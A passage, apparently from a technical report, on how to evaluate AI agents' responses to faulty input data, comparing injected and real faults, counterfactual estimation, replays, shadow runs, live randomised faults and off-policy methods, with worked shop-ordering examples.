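| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The first three models were in one comparison and the last three in a later one with more incidents. In both, the models ranked in the same order on real incidents as on injected faults. With only three models in each, though, a random order would match one time in six.

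The scores themselves transferred badly from injected faults to real incidents. DeepSeek diagnosed about four in ten injected faults but 2 of 40 real incidents, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher on the real incidents than on the injected faults. In the later comparison, the gap between the two models grew from 27 percentage points to 92.

A likely reason is that the two sets contained different mixes of faults. Kwok and colleagues measured this difference on a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (nothing in common), and the earlier comparison scored 1. The real incidents were nearly all logic errors that produced wrong results without any error message. The injected faults included duplicated records, renamed columns and missing constraints, many of which caused visible errors.

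Reweighting the injected results to match the real mix may not fix this, because the formula at the start of this section works only if faults in the same class behave alike in the test and in use. In the main benchmark, 23% of correct diagnoses of faults with an error message were unsupported, meaning that the agent had looked at less than half of the relevant evidence. For silent faults the figure was 0 out of 105. Reweighting towards silent faults would therefore predict almost no unsupported answers on the real incidents, but Kwok and colleagues found some there. "Silent" was too broad a class for the result to apply to the real incidents, although the older models tested on those incidents may also have contributed to the difference.

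### Counting setbacks in a real attempt

Evaluators can also estimate how often faults occur by watching an agent work before they build the simulation. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, had GPT-6.1 Sol direct two workers in Cairo by chat to build as many desk lamps as possible within a budget. They counted every setback that wasn't the model's fault. For example, 12 of the workers' 19 first requests for an item failed because the shop had none, not enough or only an unsuitable version. They then built a simulation of the task in which setbacks occurred at the same rates.

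When the language model running the simulation chose the workers' mistakes itself, it made the simulation too easy. All nine mistakes were late reports or detours of a few minutes, while the real workers had also misread instructions and taken wrong turns. Ahmed and Khalil therefore had a separate program draw each mistake at random, in the proportions counted in Cairo.

One real attempt gives a small sample, in this case five cases. Technicians missed a promised time in three of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 85%. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that measuring it to within 10 percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 more attempts like the first. A fault that affects one decision in a thousand would need far more observation.

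They also checked whether the simulation reproduced the intended rates. For six of eight kinds of setback, the simulated and real rates were compatible. Long car rides, however, overran in all 44 simulated cases but only 4 of 6 real ones. They also found that an error in the simulation's file of facts had caused the simulated technicians who wired the lamps to keep all 20 of their promises.

To see how much this mattered, Ahmed and Khalil replayed the trials in which the agent had a page of advice, making the technicians late as often as the real ones. With delays of 30 to 60 minutes, as in Cairo, the agents delivered about 0.04 fewer lamps on average. With delays of about two hours on the day the workers collected the parts, they delivered 1.2 to 2.3 fewer. The rate of lateness was the same, so the difference came from the size and timing of the delays.

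Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict how an agent would do with real workers. GIGO-Bench similarly lacks evidence that its scores predict how an agent would do in live purchasing, but unlike Ahmed and Khalil, Besanson had no real attempt to draw counts from.

### Faults that give themselves away

An injected fault can also differ from a real one by leaving traces of the injection. Suppose the supplier's real costs look like 6.03 or 5.87, but the injector always writes a whole number such as 4. A checker could then find every injected fault by looking for whole numbers but would miss real stale costs. An agent that distrusted the round figure would also show a smaller paired loss in the test than in use.

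Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a trace like this in their own data for *CatchBench*, a benchmark for programs that audit the records of agents' runs. They planted one of two faults in each of 188 successful runs by coding agents. In these records, every step that uses a file links to the previous step that used the same file. For a stale read, they redirected a link to an earlier step, as if the agent had relied on an old version. For dropped grounding, they deleted a link, as if the agent had acted without the information.

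In an unedited record, the link always goes to the most recent use of the file. Both faults break that pattern, so a simple rule that flagged any break found all 82 stale reads and all 106 dropped links, with no false alarms on the 188 clean runs. Both faults therefore failed the researchers' requirement that no rule based only on how the data were built should find them easily.

A detector that measured the length of the links picked out the right step for a stale read 70% of the time, against 3% for random guessing, which could have looked impressive without that check. But the edit itself lengthens a link, so this score doesn't show that the detector would find a real stale read. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the score as a diagnostic, not as evidence.

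They then rebuilt the test with records of customer-service agents. They changed a value in one of the agent's tool calls and recalculated all the links, which removed the obvious trace. Only 6 of the 660 runs had a suitable place to inject a stale read. They could inject dropped grounding in 614 runs, and none of six simple rules found it much more often than chance.

Zhao and colleagues still don't count this as a pass and list the question as undetermined. A rule that finds no trace is informative only if it would have found one that was there. They tested the six rules on planted traces and showed that only three worked. No human has yet confirmed that the planted faults look like real ones.

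Their procedure is worth copying for paired runs. An evaluator could also run the injector with the correct cost, so that the software rewrites the field without changing its value. If the agent's orders then differ from those in ordinary clean runs by more than those runs differ from one another, the injection process itself is affecting the agent.

Fault labels are easier to remove than patterns in the altered values. *When Agentic Executions Fail* removes all fault labels and injection markers from its 275 traces before a program tries to diagnose them. This stops the program from reading the answer, but any pattern in the altered values remains.

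### What unrealistic faults are good for

A fault can reveal a weakness even if it is rare or has never happened before. Besanson's checkers missed every silent unit change, and that result holds whether such changes happen daily or once in ten years. A company that uses similar rules can add a rule for units without first estimating how often they change.

Some injection methods are deliberately unrepresentative. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, says fault injection is appealing because it makes failures controllable and repeatable. One technique it covers, lineage-driven fault injection, identifies the dependencies behind a successful outcome and targets those most likely to spoil it. This will produce a much higher failure rate than ordinary use, but it finds weak points that random faults might take years to hit.

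Injecting rare faults also takes much less simulation than waiting for them to occur. If unit changes affect one day in 1,000, an evaluator would have to simulate about 100,000 days to see 100 of them, but could inject 100 with only 100 pairs of runs. Multiplying the mean loss by 1/1,000 then gives the expected loss per day. If each unit change loses the shop 80, that would be 0.08 a day, compared with 1 a day for stale costs that occur 5% of the time.

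A conflict arises when one set of faults has to serve both purposes. In *Extending GouDa*, a paper on a test data generator, Restat, Conrad and colleagues (2026) ask for data that are as realistic as possible and also cover edge cases. A dataset with enough edge cases to study will usually contain too many to be realistic. An evaluator can avoid the conflict by reporting the mean loss for each class separately, so that readers can apply their own frequencies. GIGO-Bench partly allows this because it reports results by class.

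Readers who don't know how often a fault occurs can work out how often it would have to occur to change a decision. Suppose a check that catches every unit change would cost the shop 0.5 a day, and each day with an undetected change loses it 80. The check then pays for itself if changes affect more than one day in 160. The shopkeeper doesn't need the exact rate to know that a feed is above this threshold if it changed its units twice in the past year, for a few days each time.

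## Why live systems seldom have a clean counterfactual, and what can stand in for it

Besanson notes that GIGO-Bench's purchasing task has a known clean counterfactual, which is "rarely available in production". In a simulator, the evaluator stores the true price, can run the agent again and knows how many customers came. The owner of a live shop may lack three things:

1. The true value at the time of the decision. If the shopkeeper had known the right cost, the agent would probably have received it.
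2. The decision the agent would have made on the true value. The live agent ran only once, on the value it was given.
3. The outcome that decision would have had. The shop can only observe what followed from the order it actually placed.

Suppose the feed lists a cost of 8 when the supplier charges 6. The agent orders 20 items and sells them all by noon. A month later, an audit of the invoices reveals the true cost, and when the agent is rerun with that figure, it orders 40. The shopkeeper now knows the true cost and what the agent would have ordered, but nobody counted the customers who found the shelf empty. With 40 items, the shop could have sold anywhere from 20 to 40 and earned between −40 and 160. It earned 80, so the paired loss could be anything from −120 to 80, and the shopkeeper can't tell whether the fault did harm.

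The stale cost of 4 is easier to assess because it led the shop to buy more than it would have in the clean run. If the shop sold 30 of its 60 items, demand was 30 and the fault lost the shop 120. If it sold all 60, the clean run's order of 40 would have sold out too, so the shop gained 80 from the fault. A fault's effect is therefore easier to work out when it causes overstocking than when it leaves the shelves empty.

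### The fundamental problem of causal inference

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the third gap its usual name, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment. If the unit is a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course, the school can see the pupil's score after that course, but not the score the pupil would have had after the ordinary one. In the shop, the unit is one day's trading.

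Even someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on has observed only one of the two conditions. As Holland points out, they are assuming that the light would otherwise have stayed off, which would be doubtful if it had been flickering all evening.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One, which he calls the scientific solution, is to assume that things stay the same or are alike. A researcher might assume that a device responds the same way whenever it is tested and that the first test doesn't affect the second, or that two carefully prepared samples are interchangeable. These assumptions are nearly true of a simulator that resets between runs and reuses the seed, but a live shop can't run the same day twice.

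The statistical solution estimates an average effect by treating some units and leaving others alone, but it doesn't reveal the effect on any individual unit. Holland warns that this average may be irrelevant to a particular unit if the effects vary widely. In the shop, the effects range from a loss of 120 to a gain of 80, with an average loss of 20.

The units also have to be comparable. Suppose the feed goes stale on Saturdays, when the supplier's office is closed, and the shop earns 30 more on Saturdays from its other goods. Comparing stale days with the rest gives

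$$\underbrace{10}_{\text{observed difference in profit}} = \underbrace{-20}_{\text{effect of the fault}} + \underbrace{30}_{\text{effect of Saturday}}$$

The stale cost seems to raise profit by 10. Holland calls the observed difference the *prima facie* causal effect and shows that random assignment makes it equal, on average, to the true effect.

### What nobody can score without a reference

*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) shows how much an evaluator loses when the true values are missing. The study tested seven ways of finding and repairing errors in tables of credit applicants, patient records and radiation readings. One was an ordinary program that profiled the data, and the other six used a language model, some with added tools and reference documents.

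Fadlallah first injected 30 to 33 errors into each table, along with five values that were unusual but valid. Because he knew which values he had changed, he could score the results. The profiling program did best at detection, with an F1-score of 0.561, while the best language-model version scored 0.421. The F1-score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of errors found. Repair was much harder, and only one version ever proposed a known correction, at an average rate of 2.8%.

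He then ran everything on the original tables. The profiling program reported 10 problems per run on average, and the language-model versions reported between 3.6 and 6.4. Fadlallah says these figures describe behaviour, not accuracy. A spike in the radiation readings could be a broken sensor or a real release, and nobody had checked which it was.

About 69% of the program's alarms were right in the test with injected errors, but that doesn't reliably imply that about seven of the ten errors it reported were real. The percentage depends on how many errors the table contains, and Fadlallah had added 30 or more for the test. The injected tables presumably also kept their original errors, so a correct alarm about one of those would have counted as false.

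Some faults can be defined only by comparison with a clean run. *When Agentic Executions Fail*, a benchmark of recorded traces, defines a "context overflow" as an output more than 1.3 times as large as the clean run's, and a misrouted call as one that went to a different tool from the clean run's. A live log has no clean run for comparison, so a large output there may be normal. When the model Qwen3-14B was given only the faulted trace, it listed context overflow among its top three guesses in only 1 of 25 such cases. Adding the clean trace raised its success rate by 55 percentage points on the cases where both could be compared.

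The clean trace didn't help with every fault. When the fault altered the content of a tool's reply, detection fell by 5 to 15 points, because the evaluator couldn't tell which of two plausible replies was correct. The clean trace also didn't help when the fault forced a safety check to approve a request, because the clean run had approved its request too and the traces looked alike. An evaluator can use a clean run to find a difference, but may still need the true value or the relevant policy to recognise an error.

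### What each substitute can supply

Evaluators of live systems have several partial substitutes.

| Substitute | True value | Decision on the true value | Outcome of that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected records | Yes, but late | No | No |
| Physical audit | Yes, at the time of the count | No | No |
| Replay of logged inputs | No | Yes | No |
| Shadow run | No | Yes, one step at a time | No |
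| Randomised faults with a control group | Yes | In the control group | On average |
| Off-policy estimation | No | No | On average, for decisions that appear in the logs |
| Simulator fitted to live data | No | No | Estimated by the model |

An evaluator can combine them, for example by taking the true cost from a corrected record and replaying the agent on it.

### Corrected records and data vintages

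Economic statistics are a good source of corrected records because agencies publish an early estimate and then revise it, sometimes for years. Economists call the version available on a particular date a *vintage*. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, used vintages to test the Taylor rule, a formula for the interest rate that a central bank should set:

$$R = 1 + 1.5\,\pi + 0.5\,y$$

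Here $\pi$ is inflation over the past year, and $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. If inflation is 3% and the early estimate of the gap is −1%, the rule gives a rate of 5%. If the statisticians later revise the gap to 1%, the same rule gives 6%.

Orphanides rebuilt what the rule would have recommended in each quarter from 1987 to 1992, using the estimates the Federal Reserve's staff had at the time. He compared these rates with the ones the rule gives on data from late 1994. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached nearly 2 points. By comparison, the actual interest rate's quarter-to-quarter change had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. Orphanides (2001), the journal version, also concludes that the two sets of recommendations differ considerably.

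The revised data could also mislead people about past decisions. Some observers thought the Federal Reserve had kept its rate unusually low in 1992 to help an economy held back by financial problems. But throughout that year, the actual rate was higher than the rule would have recommended using the data available at the time.

The method recovers the true value and the decision. A formula is an ideal agent for this because it always gives the same answer to the same figures. But the method can't recover the outcome, because a different interest rate would have changed inflation and output, and there is no record of what they would have been.

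It also assumes that the corrected figure is final. Orphanides found that revisions over the following four quarters changed the rule's recommendation by as much as 1.7 points. Kozicki (2004), in *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?*, points out that even the latest figures are uncertain. An evaluator therefore has to choose a vintage to treat as clean and say which one.

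Which figures to compare depends on the question. Nobody in 1992 could have used the 1994 figures, so comparing them with the 1992 figures measures the effect of what was still unknown. To measure the effect of a broken feed, the evaluator should compare what the agent read with the best figure that existed that day. In the shop, the supplier had already raised its cost to 6, so a working feed would have delivered that figure.

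Besanson names ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of data vintages, as a source of real errors for tests of SARC-DQ that he hasn't yet run. An evaluator could use an old vintage as the fault and the vintage current on the date of the decision as the clean value, so both figures would be real.

Companies can keep vintages of their own data by storing each new price alongside the old one, with the time it arrived. If the feed overwrites the old price, the shopkeeper may later know the true cost but not which price the agent read.

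### Physical audits

Sometimes the only way to find the true value is to go and look. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 of one retailer's shops and found that 65% were wrong. Kang and Gershwin report a similar finding from a retailer with close to 370,000 records, where 20% differed from the real stock by six or more items. Many of the errors were small, so counting wrong records alone would exaggerate the problem.

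These errors can lead directly to bad orders. Kang and Gershwin describe shops where a computer uses the stock record to decide how much to buy. Suppose our shop tops up its stock to 40 items each morning. If the record lists 10 items but only 4 are on the shelf, the computer orders 30 and the shop opens with 34. Once staff count the shelf, they can calculate that the right order was 36.

They still can't tell how many sales the shop lost. In an extreme case, the record lists 40 units of an item but the shelf is empty. The computer orders nothing and the shop sells nothing, so the record stays at 40 day after day. The sales log then looks as if nobody wanted the item.

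An audit also gives the true stock only at the time of the count. If staff find an error in June, they may not know whether it began in May or in January, or which orders it affected. More frequent counts narrow this down but take a lot of work. *RFID-Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2010) required daily physical counts of every product in one category across 13 shops.

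A company can reduce the work by counting a random sample. According to *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, 26.4% of the variation in errors was between product categories and only 2.7% between shops, so counting many products in a few shops would probably reveal more than counting a few products in every shop.

Random selection matters because people tend to investigate bad days. With 60 items bought at 6 each, the shop makes a loss only when demand is below 36. On each of those days, the stale cost loses the shop 120. A shopkeeper who investigated only those days would conclude that stale costs lose 120 on average, six times the true figure, because they would miss the days when the extra stock sold.

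Random audits can also supply the frequencies and sizes of real errors, which paired runs can't.

### Replays and shadow runs

Once the true value is available, the evaluator can replay the agent's logged inputs with the faulty value corrected. The log must contain everything the agent read, including its instructions, its stored notes and the outputs of its tools. The evaluator also needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time someone finds the error.

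The evaluator should replay the faulty input as well. If the live agent ordered 60 after reading a cost of 4, but replays of the same input give orders from 45 to 70, then a replay at the true cost that gives 50 is weak evidence that the fault changed the order. *When Agentic Executions Fail* reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro was rerun through its commercial interface at temperature zero, its top answer changed in 48% of cases, but its overall accuracy changed by no more than about a point. Replays of hosted models are therefore likely to be more reliable for averages than for a single disputed order.

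Researchers have begun to use replay on language-model agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* describes an earlier system, AgenTracer, that uses counterfactual replay and deliberate changes to find which agent and which step caused a failure. AgenTracer is used to find the agents' own mistakes, but an evaluator could use the same approach to test whether correcting a piece of data would have changed a decision.

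A *shadow run* makes the comparison while the system is live. A second copy of the agent sees the same situation but gets its data from a better source, and the software records the copy's decision without carrying it out. This avoids the problem of withdrawn models, but it requires a better source, and a company that had one would normally give it to the live agent. Shadow runs therefore make most sense when the better source is too slow or expensive to use every day, such as phoning the supplier, which can be done on a sample of days.

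A shadow run also can't carry the effects of its own decisions from one day to the next, because it starts each morning with the stock the live agent left. In the earlier example of five stale days, the shadow agent would therefore order 20 fewer items than the live agent each day, or 100 fewer in total. An agent with the right cost throughout would have bought only 20 fewer over the five days.

### Randomised faults in live traffic

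Replays and shadow runs don't show what would have happened after a different decision. To observe that, an evaluator has to let some live decisions differ. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this at Netflix, the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP). It tests whether video streaming keeps working when one of the many programs behind it slows down or fails.

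LaunchDarkly's *Testing in Production the Netflix Way* explains the procedure. To test whether a program can survive the failure of another program it calls, ChAP makes two small copies of the calling program and sends a very small share of customers to each. One copy is the control, and customers sent to the other get the injected failure. Engineers then compare the two groups, as in the website tests mentioned earlier.

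This is Holland's statistical solution, so it estimates the average effect, not the effect on a particular customer. It also assumes that the groups don't affect each other. If half of a supplier's customers had agents that read a cost of 4, their extra orders might empty the warehouse and harm the control group too, so the comparison would understate the harm.

Netflix limits the harm by keeping the groups small, which also limits what it can detect. Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netfix*, says that too much fault injection causes customers unnecessary pain, while too little leaves engineers unable to tell whether the system has a weakness.

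A live trial at the shop can't reuse the same customers, so it needs the 545 stale days and 545 clean ones calculated earlier for a standard error of 10. At 20 a day, the shop would lose about 10,900 over the stale days. Halving the standard error would quadruple both the number of days and the loss. The shop would lose nothing if it used paired runs in a simulator instead.

Silent faults are also harder to contain than the failures ChAP injects. When a program returns an error, its callers can switch to a fallback, and engineers can watch the effect as it happens. An agent with a wrong price places the order, and the loss may not appear until the stock has gone to waste. *Netflix ChAP (Chaos Automation Platform)*, an unsigned summary on sysdesign-wiki, describes an extension of ChAP that tests new versions of Netflix's catalogue data on live traffic for ten minutes. If that is accurate,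 the method can also test data, at least where problems show up quickly.

A company can avoid adding harm by randomising corrections instead of faults. In a shop, staff would check the cost with the supplier and correct any error on randomly chosen days, and leave the cost unchecked on the others. The difference in average profit would measure how much the shop loses to its real errors, without anyone having to guess their kind, size or frequency.

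But real errors are rare. If the cost is stale on 5% of days, checking saves only 1 a day on average, and the trial would need roughly 124,000 days in each group to reach a standard error of 0.5. A large retailer might place that many orders, but a single shop never will. Staff could instead check every cost and randomly choose which wrong ones to correct. The trial would then need about 1,090 wrong costs, which would take about 22,000 checks, but staff would knowingly leave about half of the errors in place.

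### Off-policy estimation

Some live systems already contain a little randomness that an evaluator can use. *Off-policy estimation* uses decisions made by one policy, such as an agent reading stale costs, to estimate how another policy would have done. It is common in online advertising and recommendation, where a company can randomize a small share of its choices without much risk.

Suppose an agent that reads a cost of 4 orders 60 items nine times out of ten and 40 items otherwise, while at the true cost it always orders 40. Over 1,000 stale days, the log will contain about 100 days with an order of 40. Those days show what the clean decision would have earned. The general formula weights each logged day by how much more likely the new policy was to make the same decision:

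$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation on day $i$, $a_i$ is the order and $r_i$ is the profit. The old policy chose that order with probability $\mu$, and the new one would have chosen it with probability $\pi$. In the example, a day with an order of 40 has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and a day with an order of 60 has a weight of zero. The estimate therefore depends on the profits from only about 100 of the 1,000 days in the log.

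The method needs *overlap*, meaning that the old policy must have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. An agent that always orders 60 when it reads 4 has no overlap with the same agent reading clean data, and more logged data won't fix that. The method is therefore hard to apply to consistent agents, which are usually better.

The log must also record whatever influenced both the order and the demand. If the agent orders 40 mainly when it sees a rain forecast, those 100 days will have had fewer customers than usual. Holland notes that researchers without random assignment often rely on a weaker assumption, that the groups are comparable once they have adjusted for what was known beforehand. In the earlier example, the shopkeeper could compare stale Saturdays with Saturdays when the cost was right. If the feed is stale every Saturday, there are no Saturdays with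 the right cost to compare, which is again a lack of overlap.

For a language-model agent, the log may not include the probabilities. The evaluator can estimate them by replaying each logged input many times and counting how often the agent places each order. This works for an order the agent places 10% of the time, but one it places once in 1,000 runs would take thousands of replays to measure.

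### Simulators fitted to live data

A simulator can fill gaps in live records with estimates. In the example where the agent read the cost as 8 and sold out of its 20 items, the shopkeeper doesn't know how many more customers came. If demand is spread evenly from 0 to 100, then demand on sold-out days is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100. An order of 40 would have earned 135 on average on those days, so misreading the cost lost the shop about 55.

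That figure depends on demand that nobody observed. If demand never exceeded 30, an order of 40 would have earned only 10 on average on those days, and the fault would have saved the shop 70. Sales from days with an order of 20 can't distinguish the two cases, because they stop at 20 in both. To fit the simulator, the shopkeeper needs data from some days with larger orders.

Robotics researchers face a similar problem, because trials on real robots are expensive and simulated trials may not match real ones. Some methods pair each real trial with a simulated copy, for example by placing the same red box in the same position in both. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that such pairs can be impossible to obtain. Their method uses simulators only to decide how to bet on the results of real trials.

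Suppose, for example, that someone claims a robot succeeds half the time. The evaluator starts with 1 imaginary unit of money and bets against the claim. If the simulators suggest a much higher success rate, the evaluator might bet so that each success multiplies the money by 1.5 and each failure halves it. These bets are fair if the claim is true, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Eight successes in a row turn 1 unit into about 26, and the evaluator rejects the claim. With a smaller bet, where each success multiplies the money by only 1.25, reaching 20 units would take fourteen successes in a row.

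A bad simulator makes the evaluator bet in the wrong direction and lose money. This delays the conclusion, but the chance of a wrong one stays within the stated limit. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those from other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

A company could use this approach to learn more from a small live trial, such as the one in which staff check costs on random days. It would still give only an average, and it requires an outcome with known upper and lower limits. But it is safer than relying on the simulator's own estimate, because only the live results count as evidence.

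### When a live system comes close

A live system can provide nearly everything a simulator does if the true value arrives later, the evaluator can rerun the agent unchanged, and the agent's action does not affect whatever determines the outcome.

A small order in a large market can meet all three. Suppose a trading agent reads an out-of-date company report and buys 100 shares at 50 each. When rerun on the current report, it buys 20. A week later the shares trade at 47, so the live purchase has lost 300 and the smaller one would have lost 60. The paired loss is the difference, 240. The evaluator can calculate it because the price would almost certainly have been 47 whichever order the agent placed.

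The evaluator can rerun a whole month. Each day, the replayed agent gets the correct data and the portfolio it would have held by then, and the recorded market prices still apply. The rerun therefore captures any loss carried forward, which a shadow run misses. The evaluator must stop the agent from searching the web or reading notes written later, because it might learn how prices moved.

The third condition fails if the order is too large. Buying a million shares could push the price up, so the recorded price would partly reflect the mistaken purchase. Orphanides's interest rates fail this condition for the same reason, although the true values arrived and the formula was easy to rerun.

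An online shop can get closer to meeting the conditions by recording more, such as how many customers try to buy an item after it has sold out. If the agent reads 8, orders 20 and sells them all, and another 15 customers try to buy one, demand was 35. An order of 40 would have earned 110 instead of 80, so the fault lost the shop 30. The count would be too low if some customers saw the item was sold out and left without clicking.
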